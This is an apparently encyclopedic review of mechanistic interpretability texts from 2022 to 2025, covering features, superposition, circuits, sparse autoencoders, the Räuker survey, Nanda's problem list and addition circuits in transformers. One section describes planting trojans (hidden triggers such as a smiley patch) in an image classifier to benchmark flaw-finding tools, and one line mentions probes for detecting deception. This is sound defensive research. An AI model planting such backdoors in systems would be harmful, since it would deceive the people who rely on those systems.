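# Open-problem lists and review articles in mechanistic interpretability, 2022–2025

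## The texts, their dates and the ideas they share

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. Developers choose the network's design and training procedure, but nobody writes down how the finished network recognises a dog or continues a sentence. Researchers try to recover that method. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the two numbers and start again from zero on passing the top of the dial. The network learned a procedure that uses Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, and researchers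 understood it only in retrospect.

Results in mechanistic interpretability first appeared in blog posts, web articles and conference papers, with little to connect them. Between 2022 and 2025 a handful of longer texts collected these results and set out what remained to be done, although the field had not yet settled its basic concepts. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In*, compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, one whose members do not agree on what they are studying, how to study it or how to judge the results. Four years later Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, still used the word "pre-paradigmatic" when defining the feature, the field's most basic term. The 2025 paper counts the nature of features among the most significant open questions. The reviews and lists do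 share a vocabulary and a stock of examples, and most of both came from two articles, *Zoom In* and a 2022 paper on toy models.

### Four texts

The earliest of the four main texts is *Toward Transparent AI*, a critical survey by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2023), which circulated from July 2022, before its conference publication. It covers inner interpretability, a broader category than mechanistic interpretability that includes any method for explaining a network's internal parts. At the end of 2022 Neel Nanda, who later joined Google DeepMind, began posting *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of projects with difficulty ratings and advice. The review by Bereska and Gavves, both at the University of Amsterdam, gives definitions and connects the field to AI safety. The 2025 open-problems paper has 29 authors, and the research organisation Apollo Research synthesised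 their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

| Text | First version | Final version | Venue | Genre | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | July 2022 | August 2023 (revised after the conference of February 2023) | IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning | Critical survey of methods | Researchers, and engineers who need working tools |
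| Nanda's list | From 28 December 2022 | No new edition; a note of 19 July 2024 calls it out of date | Series of online posts | Annotated problem list | People new to the field |
| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024 | August 2024 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Review with definitions | AI researchers and practitioners |
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025 | September 2025 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Forward-looking review | Researchers choosing what to work on |

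The dates limit what each author could have known. The first version of the survey came out about seven weeks before the toy-model paper that gave the field its standard account of superposition. Nanda's list came out after that paper but before sparse autoencoders became the leading tool. In a July 2024 note, he advises against relying on the list partly because it doesn't cover them.

The four texts are also not independent of one another. Stephen Casper co-wrote the 2022 survey and the 2025 paper, and Nanda is another of the 2025 paper's 29 authors. In his acknowledgements, Nanda thanks Casper and Lee Sharkey for feedback. A term's appearance in several of these texts is therefore some evidence that a fairly small group found it useful, and weaker evidence that a wide community had examined it and agreed that it was useful.

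### Neurons and features

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for a given input. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. ReLU, the most important such function here, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are good.

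If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations on a given input are 500 numbers. One can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a 500-dimensional space, with each neuron as one axis.

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print every weight and activation, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they mean. The idea of a feature is an attempt to interpret them. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours looking at individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in the space of activations. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They described all three claims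 as speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong.

Their best-supported feature is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at one particular angle. Images that the researchers optimised to excite the neuron contain curves, as do the real photographs that excite it most. When the researchers rotated one of those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron tuned to the next angle started. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the result closely matched the original neurons. Together these findings are much stronger evidence than a plausible label, though the researchers admit that they don't rule out some rare second stimulus.

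A "direction" here is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives approximately the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender is one direction in that space and royalty another. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that features are directions, and that a vector of activations is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present.

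Unlike curve detectors, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make a network's computation hard to follow. If every neuron behaved like a curve detector, researchers could label the neurons and then read the connections, a laborious but clear task. But when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them one at a time.

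### Superposition

*Zoom In* also contains a possible explanation, which came from following one feature through the network. A neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 cleanly detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car feature across several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Superposition is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

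One example in one network could not establish such a general idea, and Bereska and Gavves list two other possible causes of polysemantic neurons. The features might be at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, so that a neuron responds to several features even though the network has no more features than neurons. Or noise during training might cause a network to spread each feature redundantly over several neurons.

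Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Toy Models of Superposition* on 14 September 2022 to show that superposition happens in at least some networks. They used small networks and artificial data whose features they knew in advance. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses *x* into fewer dimensions, giving *h = Wx*. Its transpose expands *h* back to *n* dimensions, and the output is *x′* = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*), where *b* is a bias. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on the features that the researchers chose to treat as important. Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature.

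With 20 features and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept only the five most important features. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but as the experimenters made the features sparser, it began to represent more than five by giving them overlapping directions.

A smaller case, with three features in two dimensions and no bias, shows why. Each feature has a vector of length 1, and the three vectors are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each vector with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. These products are the entries of *WᵀW*, so every active feature adds its full value to its own readout and subtracts half its value from the other two.

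| Input *x* | Readout *WᵀWx* | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the interference is entirely negative and the ReLU removes it, so recovery is perfect. When two are active at full strength, both are recovered at half strength, but if the second is only weakly active, it disappears. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and no feature is recovered. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features if the features are seldom active together.

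A simpler case than the paper's shows how seldom features must be active for the propeller arrangement to be the best. Suppose that each of the three features is 0 or 1, that each is active with probability *p* independently of the others, and that all three matter equally. The network could keep two features and drop the third, which gives an average squared error of *p*. It could give one feature its own dimension and store the other two as exact opposites, which fails only when both of that pair are active and gives an error of 2*p*². The propeller arrangement gives an error of 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Of the three, the propeller is best when *p* is below one third, the opposed pair is best between one third and one half, and dropping a feature is best above one half. At *p* = 0.05, the propeller's average error is about 0.004, against 0.05 for dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues found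 abrupt switches of this general kind in networks they trained, as they varied the sparsity and importance of the features, and called them phase changes.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also measures how much of a dimension each feature takes up. It divides the squared length of a feature's vector by the sum of the squared overlaps between that vector's direction and every feature vector, including its own. In the propeller, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension for each of the three features, which together fill the two available dimensions. In a larger model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions such as two thirds, one half (opposed pairs), three quarters (tetrahedra) and two fifths (pentagons). The researchers suspected that such regular geometry was partly an artifact of the toy model.

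The paper shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, and under what conditions. It leaves open how far large language models work this way. It also could not settle what a feature is, because the experimenters had put the features into the toy model by hand. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and preferred one, on which a feature is roughly a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network, but they warned against committing to any definition too early. The idea spread despite these open questions. Within four months, Nanda proposed in his list that newcomers check one of the paper's predictions, that important features get dimensions to themselves, against the way the language model GPT-2 stores the position of each word.

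### Circuits

The second claim in *Zoom In* concerns how a network computes one feature from another, which even a complete catalogue of features would leave out. The paper defines a circuit as a part of a network made up of some features and the weights between them. The curve detectors are again the clearest example. The weights into a curve detector from simpler curve detectors in the layer before are positive along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron in effect detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. A larger circuit in InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. For several layers it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, each suppressing the other, and then joins them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

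Olah and colleagues thought circuits were a good place to start because claims about them can be falsified. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. But a claim about a dozen neurons does not explain how a whole network behaves.

The value of such small findings depends on universality. If every network has its own features, researchers have to start again with each new model, and would do best to pick a few socially important models and hope that they stop changing every year. The authors described their evidence in 2020 as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple visual features recur across several image networks, but had not shown the same for complex features or whole circuits. Nanda's list gives a similar example from language models, where induction heads, which help a model pick up long-range patterns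 in a text, seemed to recur in every model that anyone had studied.

### Finding features and testing them

If features overlap, researchers cannot find them by examining neurons one at a time. They can instead pick a concept and look for it directly with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input and learns to predict whether, say, the text is in French. If a linear probe succeeds, the activations carry that information along some direction, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues write that probes "detect correlations, rather than causal variables".

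Ablation addresses that weakness by intervening on the network. The researcher removes a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and observes how the output changes. If the network can no longer do the task, the component was contributing to it. A small effect is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the component was not contributing or that another component compensated for its loss. For example, GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, can work out which person in a sentence is the indirect object, and researchers have found the attention heads involved (attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text). When one important head is removed, a later head takes over part of its work. Nanda's list gives this as a reason to trust ablation less than one naively would.

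Both techniques also require a researcher to choose the concept or component beforehand. A network may well use concepts that people have no word for, and finding those requires a method that identifies candidate directions on its own. Older statistical methods such as principal component analysis do this, but they cannot return more directions than there are dimensions. In the propeller example, they would return at most two directions for three features. If superposition is common, this limit makes them unsuitable.

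Sparse autoencoders are the field's main response. They belong to a family of methods called sparse dictionary learning, which by 2025 was the most popular way of splitting up a network without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network trained on the activations of the model being studied. The researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and records activation vectors *h* at some layer. The encoder turns each *h* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, typically by *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ). Each entry of *f* measures how active one learned element, or latent, is. The decoder holds one direction for each latent and rebuilds *h* by adding up those directions in proportion to *f*. Training aims to make the rebuilt vector close to the original while keeping few latents active at a time. A common version minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a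 penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of *f*. Researchers then look at the texts that most strongly activate each latent and try to identify what they have in common. Related designs change the target. A transcoder predicts the activations of the next layer, and a crosscoder can reconstruct several layers together.

The sparsity penalty is based on the same assumption as the toy model, that each feature is rarely active. Given the activations of the propeller network, an autoencoder with three latents would ideally learn the three directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose, however, that it had a fourth latent and that the first two features were often active together. Their sum has length 1 and points halfway between them. A latent for that direction could describe the pair with one active element instead of two, so the penalty would favour it, although the network has no fourth feature.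 An element of the dictionary therefore may not correspond to a feature of the network, which is a good reason to call the first a latent and keep the word "feature" for the second.

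## The 2022 survey of inner interpretability

*Toward Transparent AI*, first circulated in July 2022, reviewed more than 300 works on ways to look inside a neural network, under the name inner interpretability. The methods came from researchers in many separate parts of machine learning, most of whom didn't use the vocabulary of features and circuits. Some were trying to make networks smaller, and others wanted networks to learn a second task without forgetting the first. Räuker and colleagues argued that engineers had so far got little use out of these methods.

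The survey gives a practical reason for looking inside networks. Engineers usually judge a network by its score on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. A good score doesn't rule out failures on inputs unlike those in the test set, or a harmful bias that the test doesn't measure. Someone who studies the network's internal parts might find a flaw that nobody had thought to test for.

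The survey leaves out methods that treat the network as a black box, as well as input attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output. It focuses on inner methods because of current interest in them and because they suit certain jobs, such as editing a network by hand or detecting knowledge that a model has but doesn't output, not because it considers the other methods less valuable. Bereska and Gavves adopted the term "inner interpretability" in 2024 and treated mechanistic interpretability as one approach within it.

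### How the survey sorts its methods

Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations. A latent representation here is a layer's whole activation vector, not a single learned element of a sparse autoencoder, which is also called a latent. The survey then divides methods by timing into intrinsic methods, which change the training to make the network easier to study, and post hoc methods, which work on a network after training. The survey also lists "hazards", properties of networks that make interpretation go wrong.

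| Part explained | Intrinsic methods | Post hoc methods | Hazards with their own heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning | Weight masking | Frivolous weights |
| Neurons | Continual learning | Labelled datasets, feature synthesis, ablation, gradient-based attribution | Polysemantic neurons, frivolous neurons |
| Subnetworks | Sparsity, modularity | Modular partitioning, circuit analysis | None |
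| Latent representations | Self-explaining models, adversarial training, disentanglement | Concept vectors, probing, comparing representations | None |

The study of tokens and attention in language models falls into both timing categories, so the table omits it. Continual learning, which means training networks to learn new skills while keeping old ones, appears twice because some versions reserve weights for each task and others add neurons. The survey accepts such splits, arguing that an engineer with a goal in mind usually cares more about which part of the network a technique works on than about when it is applied.

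### Four methods and their weaknesses

Weight masking looks for a subnetwork that can do one of a trained network's tasks, such as recognising some of its image classes. The researcher trains a mask, which acts as a switch for every weight, to turn off as many weights as possible while the network keeps its performance on that task. The weights that stay on form the subnetwork. This is causal evidence, since the test removes the other weights. The difficulty is that many weights hardly matter to begin with. Researchers have pruned networks to a very small fraction of their original weights with little or no loss of performance, and Räuker and colleagues call the dispensable weights frivolous. Redundancy can also mislead, as it does in ablation, because a mask may keep only one of two groups of weights that could each do the task, even though the intact network uses both.

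Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the best-known methods for interpreting neurons. It needs a large set of images in which people have labelled features such as objects and materials. The researcher measures how closely the regions that excite a neuron match each label, typically by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two cover. If a neuron responds strongly to 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 1,500 and they share 500, the score is 500 divided by 2,000, or 0.25. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended the method to logical combinations of labels, so the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars could be described as "cat or car". Dissection has exposed undesirable biases in networks, but it can only find what is in the dataset, so the same neuron would look like a good cat detector if the dataset had no pictures of cars.

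Circuit analysis is one of four approaches to subnetworks in the survey. Another is sparsity, which makes connections easier to trace by removing most of them. It can cut the number of weights by almost a factor of 100 with little loss in performance, but Jonathan Frankle and Bau found that the neurons in pruned networks were no easier to interpret. Modular partitioning divides all the neurons into groups and studies each group separately. Casper had helped develop some of these partitioning methods, but the survey describes their success as very limited. Circuit analysis is less ambitious, since it picks out one subnetwork and ignores the rest. Räuker and colleagues object that many of its successes came from toy models and took intensive work by experts. The curve detectors in *Zoom In*, the survey's best-known predecessor, also took intensive expert work, but they came from a full-sized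 image classifier.

A concept vector is a direction in activation space that a researcher ties to a concept. To find one for "striped", the researcher can train a linear probe to distinguish striped images from unstriped ones and use the direction it learns. Researchers have used related methods to group a classifier's mistakes and to find kinds of image that were too rare in its training data. The survey cautions that the vectors for different concepts may overlap, because Elhage and colleagues had found that networks can represent more concepts than a layer has independent directions. It also cautions that one direction can correspond to unrelated concepts, depending on the length of the activation vector, as Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues reported in November 2022. Their result is hard to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis, under which a longer vector in the same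 direction should mean more of the same feature.

### The criticisms

Räuker and colleagues also criticize how researchers test interpretability methods. Their most general complaint is that researchers treat hypotheses as conclusions. A researcher might generate an image that strongly excites a neuron, see that it looks like a dog, and conclude that the neuron detects dogs. The image is a reason to suspect this, but the researcher still has to check that the neuron responds more reliably to images with dogs than to images without them. Even a successful check supports the explanation only for the kind of data tested. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2021, in a paper on what they called an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT.

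Cherry-picking makes the problem worse. Many papers present one successful example, often from a toy model, and readers cannot tell how often the method fails. The survey cites about a dozen works in which a method performed well on only a fraction of examples. It also warns that if researchers publish results only for the parts of a network that are easy to explain, the field will favour methods that can explain only simple parts. It therefore recommends that researchers test their methods on neurons or tasks chosen at random, or chosen by someone who wants the method to fail, and report the results.

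Their third criticism is of the use of small networks and easy tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. Capsule networks, which use groups of neurons to represent specific features, did impressively well on digits and were easier to interpret than ordinary image networks. But they were much less efficient, and at the time of the survey nobody had made them competitive on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. A method that works only on small networks may still be a source of ideas, but it's of little direct use on large ones. The same is true of methods that need many hours of expert attention for each explanation. The authors would rather have people screen explanations than produce them.

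The four researchers conclude from these criticisms that interpretability research is "largely unproductive" and that engineers rarely use it to evaluate or build real systems. This is a judgment based on wide reading and citations, since they don't count how many of the 300 works mistook a hypothesis for a conclusion or how many led to a working tool. It also seems to conflict with their remark, one paragraph earlier, that several techniques have by now proved useful for debugging. They seem to mean that most of the research had no practical result and a small part of it did.

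The survey recommends judging tools by whether they help engineers do something useful. A tool might help someone construct inputs that fool a network, edit the network to change its behaviour in a predicted way, or work out how it solves a task. For a benchmark, a shared test for comparing tools, the survey takes up a 2021 suggestion by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. One person plants a flaw in a network, and others try to find it with an interpretability tool. Because the first person knows what the flaw is, they can check whether a plausible explanation is correct.

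### Looking for planted flaws

Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the survey, soon helped to build such a test. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger in the image and a wrong answer. To create the trojans, they altered a small share of the training images and then trained the network for two more passes through the data.

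| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in the texture of another image | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that really is in the scene | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

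The network had four trojans of each type. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph, and the other half only on photographs of one category. For example, a strawberry patch made the network classify a red wolf as a goose, but was not meant to affect how it classified other animals. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The first experiment tested 16 attribution tools, which mark the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. The experimenters gave the tools a large advantage by using images that already contained the trigger patch and measuring only how well the marked pixels matched it. Most of the tools still struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines sharp boundaries without using the network.

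The second experiment was closer to real debugging. It tested nine synthesis tools, seven from earlier research and two new, which generate or assemble images that push the network towards a chosen answer. The tools had no images of the trigger to work from. Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the experimenters kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. They showed these images to people who had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One hundred people judged each tool, and another hundred saw the images from all nine, for a total of 1,000 participants.

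No single tool led participants to the right answer more than half the time across the 12 trojans, and some of the right answers may have been guesses. If everyone who learned nothing from the images guessed at random, a tool would score 50% when only about 43% of participants recognised the trigger. The best performers included the two new tools and an earlier method of Casper's, all of which grew out of research on attacking networks. Participants who saw the output of all nine tools did slightly better than those who saw the output of any one tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool helped people find the style trojans, even though those triggers worked at least 82% of the time.

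Some of the tools generate images that excite a particular neuron. Casper and colleagues tried them on the output neuron for the trojan's target, such as "cicada", and on the ten neurons in the previous layer whose activations, when doubled, raised the "cicada" output most. The images for the inner neurons were less helpful, which matters for methods that study single neurons. They suggest that the network spreads its response to a trigger over several neurons, and that the ten neurons also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger. Both explanations fit what researchers already suspected about polysemantic neurons, but the experiment did not test either one separately.

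The benchmark is a limited test of the methods the survey covers. Attribution to inputs lies outside the survey's scope, most of the synthesis tools work by optimising an image for its effect on the output, and nobody entered a circuit analysis or a probe. The poor scores show that several popular tools were bad at finding planted flaws in 2023, but not how well a mechanistic account of the same network would have done. The sample was also small, with twelve trojans in one main network. The authors add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real bugs, and that it is unclear how much failing this test should count against a tool.

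### Casper's sequence and the case for patience

In 2023 Casper made the argument to researchers working on interpretability for AI safety in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 online posts that began on 9 February with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. He starts by observing that almost every plan for making AI safe includes interpretability tools, yet there is a large gap between the research and its engineering applications. He asks whether tools meant to help align very capable systems in high-stakes settings should already be more helpful with real problems. In one post he criticises mechanistic interpretability in particular, and in the next he sets a challenge for its practitioners. That May, Daniel Filan interviewed him about the series and the trojan benchmark on the podcast AXRP (2023).

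The survey mentions the worry that insight into how networks work could help developers build more capable systems faster than anyone learns to oversee them. A tool that engineers like might have this effect sooner than a purely academic result. Casper replies in the series that a tool can be relevant to engineering without improving the state of the art in anything dangerous, and that he mostly has fairly simple debugging in mind. His reply answers the worry about the tools he wants, but not about the deep understanding of how networks compute that mechanistic interpretability aims for.

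The more basic objection is that exploratory science takes time. A field that had not yet agreed on what a feature is could hardly be expected to give engineers finished tools, and an early demand for applications might push researchers towards problems that are easy to score. Räuker and colleagues accept part of this, writing that some exploratory work is clearly valuable and should continue. Their survey's warning that concept vectors may overlap, for example, comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of tiny networks on artificial data with no immediate engineering use. Within a year, practitioners were learning from it about the limits of a tool they already used.

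A call for patience answers the survey's criticism about usefulness much better than its criticism about evidence. A young science can reasonably have no products yet, but it should still report more than its best examples and not treat a suggestive picture as proof. Exploratory work needs sound observations as much as applied work does, and perhaps more, because an engineer at least finds out when a tool fails. One can therefore accept the survey's demands for testable predictions and randomly chosen cases while doubting that every project should aim at debugging. Later agendas repeated many of the survey's criticisms.

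### Where the later core concepts appear

The survey contains most of the core concepts of the later literature, but in places that readers of that literature may not expect. For example, it treats polysemantic neurons as a hazard, because explanations of them are more likely to be wrong or incomplete and because attackers can exploit them. How and why they form "remains an open question", even in the final version of August 2023. The survey does mention a suggestion that neurons with one meaning become polysemantic during training because this represents information more efficiently. This is close to the reasoning behind superposition, though the survey doesn't call it that.

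The survey's main term for separating concepts is disentanglement, which means training a network so that each neuron responds to one concept. Some researchers do this with supervision, by choosing the concepts and training the neurons of one layer to match them. But other information can leak through that layer, so its neurons may carry information that their labels don't describe. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the models and the data.

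Suppose that two independent causes, *a* and *b*, produce some data, and that each follows the same bell curve around zero. The mixtures (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are then also independent and follow the same bell curve, so no method can determine from the data alone which pair is the true one. An assumption of sparsity can distinguish them. If *a* and *b* are usually zero, each mixture is active whenever either cause is, so the original pair is the sparser description. Sparse autoencoders rely on an assumption of this kind. Unlike disentanglement, sparse autoencoders and concept vectors are used to look for concepts in a network after training, without changing it.

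The survey recommends studying universality, the extent to which different networks learn similar concepts. It also lists mechanistic interpretability among the directions for future work, calling it an "ambitious but potentially very valuable" goal. The survey describes this goal as understanding a network's computations at the level of algorithms, which might mean translating the network into pseudocode, a program written for people to read. The few attempts that had succeeded used small models, simple tasks and painstaking human effort. The authors suggest borrowing techniques from the automatic writing and analysis of programs, so that software could generate and check hypotheses about a network's computations.

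The final version gives superposition no heading of its own, and the word never occurs in the body. It appears twice in the list of references, in the titles of *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Supermasks in Superposition*, a 2020 paper by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues about masks over weights. The list also includes three papers that came out after July 2022 and must have been added during revision: the one by Elhage and colleagues, the one by Black and colleagues, and a December 2022 paper on latent knowledge by Collin Burns and colleagues. The survey cites the first two as cautions about concept vectors and the third as an example of using probes to detect deception.

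A survey is good evidence of what researchers were calling things at a given date, and this one also shows that several groups were working on the same problem under different names. Räuker and colleagues say that concept vectors and disentanglement address one problem, and they describe entanglement as the general form of polysemanticity. A survey is much weaker evidence that a concept is correct. If 50 papers assume that concepts are directions and report useful results, the assumption has been convenient, but perhaps nobody has tested it against an alternative. The space a survey gives to an idea also doesn't track its importance. *Toy Models of Superposition* gets about a sentence in a survey of more than 300 works, because in 2023 it was one recent paper and the survey's categories came from the decade before it.

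## Problem lists written for newcomers, and what became of the problems

Räuker and colleagues wrote their survey to get people who already studied neural networks to work more rigorously. Five months after it first circulated, Nanda began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series for people who hadn't started yet. It has an introduction and nine posts, one for each category of problem. The categories are small language models built for study, circuits in real language models, networks trained on simple algorithms, superposition and polysemantic neurons, changes during training, techniques and automation, image models, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the features that language models learn.

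Each post explains why Nanda cares about the area, gives practical advice and links to tools, including several he made himself. Among these are TransformerLens, a software library for reading and editing a model's activations, and Neuroscope, a website showing the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in several models. He also trained 12 small language models, with one to four layers, for readers to study. Each post ends with its problems, more than 200 in total across the posts. The category counts in *Card View for COP*, an online copy of the list, add up to 339, though many entries are variants of one question and a few are just invitations to find a problem of one's own.

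### Grades, stars and a shared spreadsheet

Nanda graded the problems from A to D. By what he called very rough estimates, a beginner who had learned the basics could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, a B problem would take at least several weeks, and a C problem might fill an internship of two or three months. A D problem was an ambitious but rough idea that still had to be turned into a project. Many problems have a range, such as B to C, because they have an easy version and a hard one. A star marks the problems that excited Nanda most, and he told readers that being excited about a problem was a good reason to try it.

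He picked concrete problems on which he thought newcomers could most easily make progress, and he warned that he had left out many important directions because they were less concrete. The list is therefore a poor guide to what he considered most important. For example, he was less excited about networks trained on simple algorithms than about some of the other categories, but he included them as good practice because the researcher already knows the right answer to the task.

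A reader, Jay Bailey, wanted to see all the problems in one place and sort them by difficulty, so he made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has one column for finished work and another where people can claim a problem. Bailey asked them to add a date, so that others could tell a claim made yesterday from one made two years ago. Contributors leave a comment, and he adds it to the sheet. These are problems from five of the categories, mostly in the spreadsheet's shortened wording:

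| Category | Problem | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Small language models | "How far can you get deeply reverse engineering a neuron in a 1L model?" | B to C |
| Circuits in real language models | "Sometimes GPT knows phone numbers. How?" | C |
| Simple algorithms | "Sorting fixed-length lists." | A |
| Superposition | "What happens to their ReLU output model when there's non-uniform sparsity?" | B |
| Techniques and automation | "Can GPT-3 figure out trends in max activating examples for a neuron?" | B |

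"1L" means one layer. The superposition problem is to find out what happens in the toy model by Elhage and colleagues if some features are active much more often than others.

By May 2025 contributors had left a link or a claim beside 13 of the 33 problems about simple algorithms, 11 of the 38 about circuits in real language models, and one of the 23 about small language models. Of the three categories, simple algorithms, which Nanda had recommended mainly for practice, had the most activity. These counts are a poor measure of how many problems were solved, because some entries record only an intention to start, and a blank cell may just mean that nobody told Bailey about a result.

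### Adding five-digit numbers

One of the algorithmic problems is to work out how a one-layer transformer adds two five-digit numbers. A transformer is the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons. Nanda also asked whether the method resembles the one based on Fourier transforms that a similar network had learned for modular addition. In another category, he asked why the addition network learns each digit of the answer suddenly and at a separate time.

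Philip Quirke, the kind of newcomer Nanda had in mind, took up the subject at a 2023 hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (2023), he wrote that he knew little about analysing neural networks and had not yet run any of the experiments he proposed. His hypothesis divided column addition into small tasks. In each column, the network has to add two digits, drop the tens, and add 1 if the column to the right produces a carry. It also has to handle cases where the column to the right adds up to exactly 9, because such a column produces no carry of its own but passes on any carry it receives.

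Two random digits have a 45% chance of adding up to 10 or more and a 10% chance of adding up to exactly 9. A network that ignores carries will therefore get a typical digit right about half the time. Using carries from the neighbouring column adds about 45 percentage points, and handling columns that sum to 9 adds roughly the last five. Quirke expected the network to learn these tasks separately for each digit, usually starting with the plain sum, which would explain the separate improvements.

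Later that year, Quirke and Barez (2023) tested this account in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, using a one-layer transformer with three attention heads. They trained it on fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it could not have memorised most of the answers. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the highest digit first, whereas a person would start with the units.

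Quirke and Barez found that the three heads each handle a different part of calculating the thousands digit. One processes the two digits in the thousands column, another determines whether the hundreds column adds up to less than 9, exactly 9 or more than 9, and the third determines whether the tens column produces a carry. The MLP then turns these results into a digit. There are only 60 possible combinations (10 × 3 × 2), few enough for the MLP to memorise.

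Quirke and Barez tested the division of labour with ablations. On questions without carries, replacing the output of the main adding head with its average raised the loss, a measure of error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. An appendix gives somewhat different figures but the same contrast. They also removed the output of all the heads at a single step of the calculation. For one such step, this produced 97 answers in which only the second digit was wrong, while the next most common pattern of errors occurred seven times. Each step therefore seems to compute one digit.

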